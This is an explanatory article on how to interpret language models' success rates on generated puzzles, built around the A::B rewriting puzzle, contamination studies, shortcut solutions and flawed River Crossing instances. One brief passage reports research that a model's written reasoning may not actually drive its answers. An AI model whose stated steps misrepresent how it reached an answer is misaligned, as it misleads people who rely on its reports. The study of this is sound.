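# Reading success rates on newly generated puzzles as evidence of what a model can do

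## What a success rate on new puzzle instances measures

Researchers who want to know whether a language model can do some kind of task, such as adding long numbers or following a set of formal rules, often write a program that generates puzzles of that kind. They give the model a batch of these puzzles and calculate its success rate, the share of attempts that are correct. They usually conclude from this rate that the model can or cannot do the task. That conclusion also covers many puzzles the model was never given, so it needs an argument as well as a success rate.

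### A puzzle small enough to do by hand

VictorTaelin, in *GPTs dumb*, a note on the code-sharing site GitHub, set out a puzzle with the name A::B, which became the subject of a public prompting contest in April 2024 (a contestant won it). The puzzle has four symbols, or tokens: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. A problem is a row of these tokens. Whenever two neighbours have their hash signs facing each other, one of four rules applies:

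- `A# #A` vanishes
- `B# #B` vanishes
- `A# #B` turns into `#B A#`
- `B# #A` turns into `#A B#`

Equal letters vanish and unequal letters change places. The solver keeps going until no hash signs face each other, and the row that remains is the answer. Here is VictorTaelin's own example:

```
B# A# #B #A B#     start
B# #B A# #A B#     A# #B changed places
A# #A B#           B# #B vanished
B#                 A# #A vanished
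```

In the top row, only the second and third tokens face each other. After they swap, two pairs can vanish in either order, because the pairs share no token.

Solving the puzzle requires carefully applying four rules, sometimes many times, but no knowledge of the world. For example, if six `A#` stand in front of six `#B`, each `A#` has to pass every `#B`, which takes 36 rewrites.

### The parts of a test

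The row `B# A# #B #A B#` is one instance. The task class is the set of puzzles that a claim is about, together with its range of sizes and its rules for what counts as a solution. An example is all rows of twelve A::B tokens, with the fully rewritten row as the only correct answer. Each token can be one of four kinds, so this class has 4¹² = 16,777,216 instances.

People can confuse a single puzzle instance with the whole class of puzzles. VictorTaelin typed a random seven-token row as an illustration, and some readers thought that row was the whole challenge, so the note needed a correction. Solving one particular row is much easier than solving any row that comes up.

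A generator is the program that produces the instances. For A::B it can be as simple as twelve random picks from four tokens. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning about arguments that attack and defend one another, uses a more elaborate generator, x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s), where x is one instance. Here τ picks one of twelve tasks, ℓ picks one of fifteen configurations that control features such as the depth of a derivation, p and c are two orderings, and s is the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices. The program also discards candidates that fail its checks. Any such filter is part of the generator, because it changes which instances a model is tested on.

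The prompt is the text the model receives along with the instance. In *GPTs dumb*, it contains an explanation of the rules, the worked example, a slot for the row and a request for a full step-by-step computation. Only the row changes from one instance to the next.

The success rate also depends on the scoring rule, which determines which answers count as correct, and the output limit, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce in one answer. Tokens here are word pieces, the units in which a language model reads and writes, not A::B's four symbols.

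Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an instance on one attempt and fail it on the next. For this reason, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a model attempt a task several times, and calls each attempt a trial in its engineering guidance.

### The rate is an average, and two people choose what goes into it

Fix the model, the prompt, the output limit and the scoring rule. Each instance x then has some probability p(x) that the model solves it. Write D for the generator's distribution, so that D(x) is the probability that the generator produces x. The success rate is the average of p(x) over D:

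$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

In words: weight each instance's chance of success by how often the generator produces that instance, and add everything up.

The tester estimates R by drawing some instances, scoring each answer 1 or 0, and taking the mean. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* why this works. The score on a question equals that question's own mean plus a random part that averages zero, so the mean of many scores approaches the mean over all the questions that could have been drawn. Sample sizes vary in practice. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) averaged over 20 random instances for each difficulty setting, and a mean over 20 instances can still be well away from R.

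For an ordinary exam, Miller has to suppose that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. A generator has an actual population, which is whatever the program can produce, and anyone with the code can inspect it. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test set (a benchmark), from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. R is a generalized accuracy in which the generator defines "similar".

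The example below shows how much the success rate depends on D and on the prompt. Suppose the task class contains only the three instances listed, with invented probabilities. The short prompt asks for the answer straight away, and the long prompt asks the model to write out every rewrite.

| Instance | Rewrites needed | p(x), short prompt | p(x), long prompt | Even generator | Easy-heavy generator | Hard-heavy generator |
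|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `#A #B #B A# B#` | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| `B# A# #B #A B#` | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| `A# A# A# #B #B` | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With the short prompt and the even generator, R is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 60%. The easy-heavy generator raises it to 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 80%, and the hard-heavy one lowers it to 40%. With the long prompt, the rates for the same three generators are 90%, 95% and 85%, in that order. The same model's success rate therefore ranges from 40% to 95% depending on the generator and the prompt, and each of the six rates is correct for its own combination of the two.

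Gaps of this size occur in real tests too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports one model's scores on these games under two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. The model scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. Under a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same reasoning-effort setting and 99.9% at its best setting. Reducing the effort setting to "low" under the standard harness cut the score to 17.5%. These scores measure how efficiently a player uses its moves, so they are not plain success rates, but they depend on things outside the model in the same way.

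One response is to average over prompts as well as instances. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when mean performance over a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts is significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. In the example above, the even generator would give 75% if each prompt were used half the time. This guards against a single lucky or unlucky wording, but the evaluator also has to choose and justify a distribution of prompts.

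### Why testers generate fresh instances

A fixed list of questions is a fair test only while the model has not been trained on it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where test questions are published, often with their answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats leakage of test questions into training data as likely even when developers act in good faith.

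The best direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four base models, meaning models without the extra training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the official answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one programming problem, it also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

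The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. On GSM8K the Baidu model fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The recalculated figure is best read as a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Leakage varies a great deal between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and lost only 1.5 points on average. Nobody could have identified this difference from the original scores alone. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand.

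A fresh instance is one that the tester generates for the test, so that its exact text is unlikely to be in the training data. How unlikely this is depends on how many instances the task class contains. There are only 4⁷ = 16,384 seven-token A::B rows, and VictorTaelin pointed out in *A::B Prompting Challenge* that all their solutions could fit into a prompt. There are 1,024 times as many twelve-token rows, so one drawn at random has probably never appeared anywhere. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a collection of reasoning tasks, each of which is a program that generates instances at adjustable difficulty, because models quickly memorize fixed sets of questions.

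The main alternative to generating new puzzles is keeping the test questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the testing programme that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its datasets out of developers' reach. This suits questions that no program can generate, such as ones experts write by hand, but it works only as long as the questions stay secret. A tester with a generator can draw a new batch at any time, though Angulo and colleagues describe a case where "the item is new, but the template is not", meaning that a new puzzle may still be of a familiar kind.

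### Performance and ability

Performance is how many answers a model got right on a particular set of instances with a particular prompt. Ability is what the tester hopes to learn about from that result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call ability "competence" and define it as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. Philosophers disagree about what an ability is, and this definition depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions". A model can perform well without the ability being tested or perform badly despite having it, just as a student can pass by cheating or fail a familiar subject because of nerves.

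The two students correspond to two faulty inferences. One is to infer general ability from success. A program that has no ability to apply the A::B rules and only copies out the row it receives still gives the correct answer whenever no rewriting is needed. This happens when every token with its hash on the left comes before every token with its hash on the right. A row of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible patterns of hash directions, and n + 1 of them meet this condition. The program therefore scores 6/32, or about 19%, on random five-token rows and 13/4096, or about 0.3%, on random twelve-token rows.

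R is an average over D, so even a perfect score gives no information about p(x) for rows that the generator never produces. A model that solves every five-token row has never had to make more than six rewrites, so its score doesn't show whether it would solve a row that needs 36.

The other mistake is to infer inability from failure. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models usually guard against reading too much into success, but much less often against reading too much into failure. They describe a 2022 comparison in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task itself. In 2023, Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, and the models did as well as the people or better. The earlier result was a sound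 measurement of performance, but it compared people and models under different conditions.

The same mistake is easy to make with A::B. A model that writes out the whole row after each rewrite may apply the rules correctly thirty times, then reach the output limit before giving an answer and score 0, the same as a model that cannot apply the rules.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both inferences, citing a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she did not understand the question's wording. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sets a sensible condition for still crediting a system with a capability after a failure, which is that some plausible explanation must account for the failure better than the absence of the capability does. Its example is language models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks,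 "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which makes the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. To explain a model's errors on A::B rows this way, someone would have to find a similar explanation and show that it fits those errors.

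## Stating the claim and defining the task class

The dispute about A::B began with a social-media post that called it "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a question on a play-money prediction market, preserves the wording. The post gives no row length or success rate, so two people could test its claim, get opposite results and both be right.

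Even the word "GPTs" is unclear. OpenAI uses the name for its own models, but VictorTaelin's contest after the post was open to any public model based on the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. VictorTaelin recommended Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus alongside two versions of GPT-4.

### One sentence, several claims

To make the sentence testable, someone has to name the model, the range of sizes, the distribution of instances, the help the model may use and the success rate it has to reach. Different choices produce claims that differ in truth value:

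| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No GPT can solve the seven-token row in the post. | False, as VictorTaelin conceded |
| No public GPT can solve 90% of random twelve-token rows, even with a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, if it may not run code. | False since April 2024, when a contestant won |
| No GPT will ever solve twenty-token rows without running code. | Not tested by the contest |
| GPT-5 cannot consistently solve rows of twenty or more tokens from the post's own prompt, without tools. | Depends on a test of one model with one prompt |
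| No GPT can solve rows of every length. | True, but trivially |
| No GPT can carry out a long series of rewrites. | Not settled by the contest, which scored only final answers |

The claim about every length is trivial because some answers are longer than the contest's limit of 32,000 tokens. For example, a row of a million `A#` tokens needs no rewriting, so its answer is the row itself, which is too long to submit. A person with one sheet of paper would also run out of room.

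Claims that begin with "no GPT" cover every model and every prompt, including prompts nobody has written yet. One model and prompt that succeed together refute such a claim, but no number of failures can establish it. A claim about one named model with one fixed prompt is narrower, but test results can support it as well as count against it.

The prediction market's question is of this modest kind, since it requires the post's prompt word for word, with only the row changed. Commenters there noted that the contest solutions relied on specially written prompts, and one called the winning output "comically long and verbose". A model could therefore solve A::B with a contestant's prompt and fail with the original one. The question doesn't specify a required success rate. Its author asks for "good consistency" and reserves the right to judge what that means.

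### Seven, twelve or twenty tokens

The prompt in the original post included a seven-token row near the end, `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, which some readers mistook for the whole challenge. When VictorTaelin offered a prize for twelve-token rows, some accused him of moving the goalposts. He replied that the row was "merely an example, and nothing else", and apologized.

He argued for a longer row because a prompt could hold the solutions to every seven-token row. He is right in principle, but the contest's rules would have excluded such a prompt, because they capped prompts at 8,000 word pieces and the full table of rows and answers comes to about 185,000 A::B tokens. For twelve-token rows, the table would need about 300 million. A table of answers is therefore a realistic worry at seven tokens, if the model accepts very long prompts, but not at twelve.

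The table below compares the three lengths. The average is over all rows of that length, each counted equally.

| Tokens in the row | Rows in the class | Most rewrites needed | Average rewrites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16,384 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 36 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 100 | 12.9 |

The charge of moving goalposts is fair when applied to the original post. It told readers to "just show them this prompt", and the prompt contained one particular row, so anyone who got a correct answer on that row had refuted the post as written. The charge is much weaker against the contest. VictorTaelin admitted that the original statement was "absolutely wrong", then published a new claim with a length, a success rate and a deadline, and paid when he lost. Changing a claim after seeing the result does harm when the new claim is presented as the same one, but he openly replaced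 a refuted claim with a more precise one, which is good practice.

The move to twenty tokens is harder to judge. VictorTaelin wrote on the contest page that he chose twelve tokens to make a solution possible, and that a win would not mean GPTs could solve the puzzle in general. He predicted that no GPT would ever solve it with twenty tokens without running code. He was answering a question about whether he expected anyone to win, so he doesn't appear to have invented the reservation after losing. But he gave no success rate for twenty tokens, and the prize didn't depend on them.

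A win at twelve tokens is also stronger evidence about performance at twenty than he allowed. Between those lengths, the maximum number of rewrites rises from 36 to 100, but the average only about doubles, to 13. According to the contest page, its twelve-token rows needed between 0 and 24 rewrites, so the harder ones required more rewriting than a typical row of twenty. The win still doesn't prove that a model can handle twenty tokens, because a longer row gives it more tokens to copy at every step, and a model can reach a 90% success rate while failing on the hardest rows.

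He also argued that a dedicated person could solve twenty-token rows almost every time, just as the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project multiplied 20-digit numbers with over 99% success. He may well be right, but multiplication is a different task, and he reported no test of people on A::B. Comparing models with people needs a separate claim, with the same rows and the same kind of help for both.

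### Getting the answer without the rewriting

VictorTaelin wanted the contest to show that GPTs cannot perform "long symbolic manipulations", which is a claim about procedure. The contest scored only whether the answer contained the correct final row. In A::B, a shortcut gives that row without any rewriting, so a correct answer does not show that the model performed the manipulations.

Call `A#` and `B#` right-facing, since their hash is on the right, and call `#A` and `#B` left-facing. The shortcut has three steps:

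1. Take the `A` tokens alone. Treat each `A#` as an opening bracket and each `#A` as a closing bracket, match them in the usual way, and delete the matched pairs.
2. Do the same with the `B` tokens.
3. Write down the remaining left-facing tokens in their original order, then the remaining right-facing tokens in theirs.

Every A::B rule applies to a right-facing token directly followed by a left-facing one. Two tokens facing the same way therefore never swap places, so the remaining tokens of each kind keep their original order. The rewriting stops only when no right-facing token is directly before a left-facing one, which means all the left-facing tokens are at the front.

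To find out which tokens survive, we can look at the `A` tokens alone. When an `A#` changes places with a `#B`, the order of the `A` tokens stays the same. The row of `A` tokens changes only when an `A#` and a `#A` meet and vanish, and those two are always neighbours in that row. The `A` tokens therefore cancel like matching brackets until no `A#` stands anywhere before a `#A`, since otherwise the full row would still contain a facing pair. The same argument holds for the `B` tokens.

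The rewriting also has to end, because each rewrite reduces the number of pairs in which a right-facing token stands somewhere before a left-facing one. With n tokens, there are at most n²/4 such pairs at the start, so the rewriting takes at most 36 steps for twelve tokens and 100 for twenty.

Here is the shortcut on the twelve-token example from the contest page, with dots for deleted tokens:

```
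A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#     start
A# .  .  A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#     B# and #B matched; there is no #A
#B #B #B A# A# A# A# A# A# A#           left-facing first, then right-facing
```

The last line is the solution on the contest page. Rewriting reaches it in twelve steps, while the shortcut needs one deletion and a rearrangement. In the worked example from *GPTs dumb*, `B# A# #B #A B#`, the two `A` tokens match and the first `B#` matches the `#B`, leaving only the final `B#`, which is again correct. On the seven-token row from the original post, the shortcut gives `#A B# B#`, the same row that seven rewrites produce.

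A model that uses this shortcut gets every answer right without applying the four rules. The contest would even have allowed a contestant to explain the shortcut in the prompt, since prompts could contain anything. The shortcut saves more work as the row gets longer. Applying the rules to fifty `A#` tokens followed by fifty `#B` tokens takes 2,500 rewrites, and writing out the whole row after each one takes 250,000 tokens. The shortcut only requires moving the fifty `#B` tokens to the front.

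Whether the shortcut counts as cheating depends on the claim. For someone who wants correct final rows, it is a better method, and a model that discovered it unaided would have done something impressive. But correct answers are weak evidence that a model can follow given rules for a long time.

A claim about procedure therefore needs its own definition of success. For A::B, the task could require the model to write out every intermediate row, and a program could check that each row follows from the previous one by exactly one legal rewrite. This would show that the written steps are valid, but not that the model used them to reach its answer, since it might have found the answer another way and filled in the steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which covers puzzles such as mini Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi, reports that rewarding a model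 for correct answers does not ensure that its written reasoning affects those answers.

Another way to study the procedure a model uses is to change the information in the prompt. *TempoBench* (2025) gives models a system's transition tables, which list how it moves from one state to the next, and hides more and more of their contents. The aim is to tell whether a model works through the system or retrieves an answer from its description.

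### What "in general" can mean

What it means for a model to solve a puzzle "in general" depends on how many instances the task class contains and how their sizes are distributed.

The class of twelve-token rows is finite. "In general" could mean every row in the class, in which case one wrong answer refutes the claim, or it could mean a stated share of the rows. A model that solves 90% of them still fails about 1.7 million, and these may include all the rows that need the most rewriting.

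The class of A::B rows of any length is unbounded, and no generator can make every length equally likely. "The success rate on A::B" therefore has no value until someone decides how often each length comes up. It is usually clearer to write R(n) for the success rate at length n and to require a rate r at every length in a range:

$$R(n) \ge r \quad \text{for every } n \text{ from } n_{\min} \text{ to } n_{\max}$$

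Requiring a success rate of at least r at every length is stricter than requiring an average of r over the range. A model that solved every row of 1 to 19 tokens and no row of 20 would average 95% over the twenty lengths. A claim about rows longer than any tested needs further reason to think the model's method still works at those lengths.

A claim should also give the sizes as numbers, because labels such as "easy" and "hard" can mislead. In *REASONING GYM*, the A::B generator makes ten-token rows on its easy setting and 25-token rows on its hard one, so neither directly tests a claim about twelve or twenty tokens. The 4×4 Sudoku generator leaves 8 to 12 cells empty on its easy setting but only 6 to 10 on its hard one, which if anything makes the hard puzzles easier.

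Some puzzles have only one instance per size. In the standard Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs, and the player moves them one at a time to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A hundred attempts with seven disks are all attempts at the same puzzle, whose solution appears in many textbooks, and a tester cannot generate a new instance of that size. For such puzzles, "in general" can only refer to a range of sizes.

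The tester can enlarge the class of Tower of Hanoi puzzles by letting the start and goal be any two different legal arrangements. Each disk may be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule then fixes the order on each peg, so seven disks have 3⁷ = 2,187 legal arrangements. That gives 2,187 × 2,186 = 4,780,782 instances. But this is a new task class, and a model that knows the textbook solution may fail on it.

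"In general" sometimes also covers other kinds of puzzle. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) separates these meanings in its test sets. The researchers trained models on easy versions of various tasks, then tested them on new instances of the same difficulty, on harder versions of the same tasks, and on kinds of task absent from the training, such as counting letters or primes. They also combined the results into an overall score, the geometric mean. Hypothetical rates of 90%, 40% and 10% would combine to 33%, which describes none of the three abilities, so the separate rates are more useful for judging a claim.

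### A template for the claim

The contest stated most of what a testable claim needs, while the prediction about twenty tokens left much of it open:

| Part of the claim | Contest, April 2024 | Prediction about twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any public transformer model released before the contest | Any GPT, at any time |
| Sizes | 12 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Distribution | Random rows needing 0 to 24 rewrites | Not stated |
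| Permitted help | Prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, one answer of up to 32,000, no code, no training on the puzzle | No code interpreter |
| Success | Correct final row in the answer | Not stated |
| Required rate | 90%, tested as 45 correct out of 50 | Not stated |

Twelve-token rows can need up to 36 rewrites, and even the contest's distribution leaves it unclear whether rows needing 25 to 36 belonged to the class.

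The condition on training has become more important since 2024. The A::B generator in *REASONING GYM* is public, and the paper includes it in a sample training configuration. A newer model may have trained on thousands of A::B rows. Its success could then be real but weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar rules. Outsiders usually cannot check what a commercial model was trained on, and when they can't, the claim should list the training as unknown.

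A claim about a model's success rate also has to specify how repeated attempts are counted. *GlyphBench* (2026) gives each model three attempts at each of 3,100 puzzles and calculates two rates from the same 9,300 answers. The first is the share of all attempts that are correct. The second, pass@3, is the share of puzzles that the model solves at least once. A model that solves every puzzle on exactly one of its three attempts scores 33% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

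A general template is:

> [Model and version], with [permitted help] and [number of attempts], achieves [definition of success] on at least [rate] of instances drawn from [distribution] at each size from [smallest] to [largest].

Filled in for A::B, with a required rate of 90% taken from the contest, it becomes:

> Model M gives the correct final row for at least 90% of starting rows at each length from 12 to 20 tokens, where each token is picked independently and with equal probability from the four. The model is a named version run at fixed sampling settings with the prompt from *GPTs dumb*. It uses no code, has had no training on A::B, and gets one attempt of up to 32,000 tokens per row.

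For a claim about procedure, the definition of success changes:

> Under the same conditions, for at least 90% of rows at each length from 12 to 20 tokens, Model M writes out every intermediate row, applies exactly one legal rewrite at each step, and ends with the correct final row.

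## Generating instances and checking that they are solvable and hard enough

A generator can produce thousands of instances in seconds, but some may have no solution, some may be repeats, and some may be so easy that a program that ignores the rules gets them right. To deal with these problems, the tester first solves every instance with a program, because the later steps use the results. The tester then removes duplicates, measures difficulty, calculates what a trivial strategy would score and, where the claim requires it, samples evenly across difficulty levels.

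### Taking a generator from a library

Testers can take some generators from existing collections. REASONING GYM, the collection that includes A::B, had 105 generators when *Reasoning Core* (2026) listed their defects. Each task in REASONING GYM has a generator and a verifier, a program that checks answers. The tester gives the generator a random seed and a configuration, a set of parameters for size and difficulty. Anyone with the same version of the library can recreate the test from the same seed and configuration.

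*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) uses the library for Futoshiki, among other puzzles. In Futoshiki, the solver fills a square grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and every inequality sign between neighbouring cells holds. The difficulty parameter ranges from 0 to 3, and higher values put more inequality signs in the grid. The lower test level has 5×5 grids and a parameter of 1 to 2, and the next has 6×6 grids and a parameter of 2 to 3. Each level has 96 test puzzles.

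These settings control how the generator builds a puzzle, but they don't guarantee that a model will find it harder. An extra inequality sign, for example, is also an extra clue. The grid and the parameter change together, so a lower success rate at the second level wouldn't show which caused it. *ArgGYM* rightly describes its fifteen configurations as representing "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty".

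### Solving every instance with a program

This check is easy for A::B because every row has exactly one answer. A careful tester would write two solvers, one that applies the four rules and one that uses the bracket-matching shortcut, and compare their answers. If the answers differ, at least one solver has a bug.

Other puzzles need more elaborate solvers. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Reasoning Core* (2026), describes a library that passes its puzzles to established outside programs, such as theorem provers for logic and a planning engine for planning problems. These programs took years to develop, and a solver written for one test is unlikely to match them.

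A verifier can't replace a solver, because rejecting wrong answers doesn't establish whether a right one exists. The River Crossing puzzle shows what can happen without a solver. N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds at most k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.

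In June 2025, the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) used River Crossing as one of four puzzles to study how models cope as problems grow. The researchers set the boat's capacity to 2 for two or three pairs and to 3 for larger numbers. But six or more pairs cannot cross with a capacity of 3. A simulator checked every move, so it rejected every attempt at these unsolvable instances, and the attempts counted as failures.

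For a boat that holds at least two people, the puzzle has a solution exactly when

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k - 1.$$

A boat for two can therefore take up to three pairs across, a boat for three can take up to five, and a boat for four can take any number. A tester who didn't know this condition could still have found the error with a short program. With N pairs, each of the 2N people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are 2²ᴺ⁺¹ arrangements, or 8,192 for six pairs. A computer can search all of them almost instantly.

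Opus and Lawsen (2025) pointed out the error within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits an AI model as its first author. They compared it to penalizing a logic program for reporting that an unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. The comparison is fair for a model that answered "this cannot be done", but they don't say how many answers did so, and a model that confidently listed illegal moves also scored zero. To test whether models can recognize impossible puzzles, a tester can include some on purpose, provided that the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer and the scoring rule accepts it.

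A later version of the Apple paper limits River Crossing to at most five pairs, which removes the impossible instances. It says the puzzle's dynamics change beyond that size, but doesn't call the dropped instances unsolvable. Part of the original result still holds after the correction, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, which is solvable in 11 crossings.

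The solver should also check whether an instance has more than one answer. The audit in *Reasoning Core* found six REASONING GYM generators that store a single answer without establishing that it is the only one. One of them makes letter jumbles. The letters A, E and T can spell "eat", "tea" or "ate", so a test that stores only one of these words marks two correct answers wrong.

### Removing duplicates

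Repeated instances make a test look larger than it is, and they are more likely when the task class is small. In a set of 50 random seven-token A::B rows, the chance that at least one row appears twice is about 7%. For twelve-token rows, the chance is below one in 10,000.

Comparing the text of the instances finds only exact copies, but the same puzzle can be written in different ways. In an A::B puzzle, swapping the letters A and B throughout a row gives the same puzzle under other names, with the same number of rewrites. Reading the row from right to left and reversing each token also gives an equivalent puzzle, so one puzzle can appear as up to four different rows. In Sudoku, renaming the nine digits alone can give 362,880 versions of one puzzle. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), which tests visual reasoning with generated games, keeps structured data on each instance for removing duplicates,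 which is sensible because two images can look quite different and show the same position.

A test can keep some disguised copies. If the claim is about random rows, a row and its renamed version are separate members of the class, and both can belong in the test. But the tester should count them as distinct puzzles only if a model could plausibly solve one and fail the other for reasons that matter to the claim.

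The tester should also remove any instance that appears in the prompt or on a public page. The twelve-token example from VictorTaelin's contest has been online with its solution since April 2024.

### Measuring difficulty

A puzzle's size can be a misleading measure of its difficulty, though it is the most convenient one because the tester sets it directly. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the River Crossing experiment using only solvable configurations, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made ten attempts at each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

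Even 100 pairs can be easy to move with a four-seat boat. It holds two complete pairs, so the solver can send two pairs over, bring one back and repeat. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. For 100 pairs, this takes 98 round trips and one last crossing, or 197 crossings. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and the solver has to keep track of who is with whom.

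The number of moves is no better than size as a measure of difficulty. Five pairs with a boat for three need 11 moves, as do three pairs with a boat for two, but the first puzzle was very hard for Gemini and the second was easy. Only one model was tested, and ten attempts per configuration are too few to rank puzzles of similar difficulty, but the contrast between 5 pairs and 100 is too large to be due to chance. A solver would also have caught an error in the researchers' discussion, which describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier to solve, although their own solvability condition rules these out.

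Opus and Lawsen propose measuring how much searching a puzzle requires. In Tower of Hanoi, a fixed rule gives every next move, so even a long solution takes little search, while River Crossing requires the solver to explore. Shojaee and colleagues reply in the later version of their paper that this doesn't explain failures on small puzzles, where there is little to search. The sizes of the puzzles support their reply, since three pairs and a boat have at most 128 arrangements and eight disks on three pegs have 6,561, yet the models in their study did better on Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions with more than two pairs during training. That may be right, but they had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested.

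They also found that accuracy fell as the number of moves rose within one kind of puzzle, but that this pattern did not hold across different kinds. A tester can therefore use the number of moves to compare the difficulty of instances of the same puzzle, as long as the other settings, such as the size of the boat, stay the same.

### Counting rewrites in A::B

For A::B, the natural measure of difficulty is the number of rewrites. Two rewrites that are possible at the same time never share a token, so the order the solver chooses doesn't change the total. This count is a good measure for a model that follows the rules, but not for one that uses the shortcut.

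A row needs at most one rewrite for each pair in which a right-facing token stands somewhere before a left-facing one, so the maximum is 6 × 6 = 36 rewrites for twelve tokens and 10 × 10 = 100 for twenty. Hardly any row comes close to these limits. Only two of the 16,777,216 twelve-token rows need 36 rewrites: six `A#` followed by six `#B`, and six `B#` followed by six `#A`. In every other row, some tokens are already in the right order or vanish before passing everything in their way. A test of 50 random rows has about a six-in-a-million chance of including either of the two.

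VictorTaelin gave both the maximum of 36 rewrites and an average of 6 on the contest page, and the average describes the test much better. A random twelve-token row starts with an average of 16.5 of the pairs described above, but when two tokens vanish, their other pairs vanish too, so the average number of rewrites is about 6. A report that a model "solved puzzles that take up to 36 steps" may describe a test in which no row needed more than 20.

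### Puzzles that people find hard

Puzzle difficulty can also be measured by timing people or counting their mistakes. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, tested how well difficulty for people predicts difficulty for models. They gave 100 puzzles from five families to people and to three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured response time for people and the number of reasoning tokens used for models.

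Within a family, puzzles that took people more effort also tended to take models more effort, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. People took longest on the arithmetic puzzles, which involve making 24 from four given numbers, but every model used the least reasoning on them. Mazes were the hardest family for the models but easier than average for people.

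People's times could therefore help to rank A::B rows against each other, but we can't use them to determine whether A::B is harder for a model than Sudoku. Both people and models solved the study's puzzles reliably, so the study compares effort and provides little evidence about failure. It also measures people's effort in seconds and models' effort in tokens, which are different kinds of effort.

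Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple predictors to estimate how likely a model was to solve competition mathematics questions, using its internal activity before it began to answer. When they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the correlation between the predicted difficulty and difficulty scores based on students' results fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Some of this drop may come from the predictors, which also became worse at predicting the model's actual success rate. The model also wrote more on questions that students found hard, even when it could solve them comfortably. This is a reason for caution about token counts, including those of Wang and colleagues, because a long answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model was close to failing.

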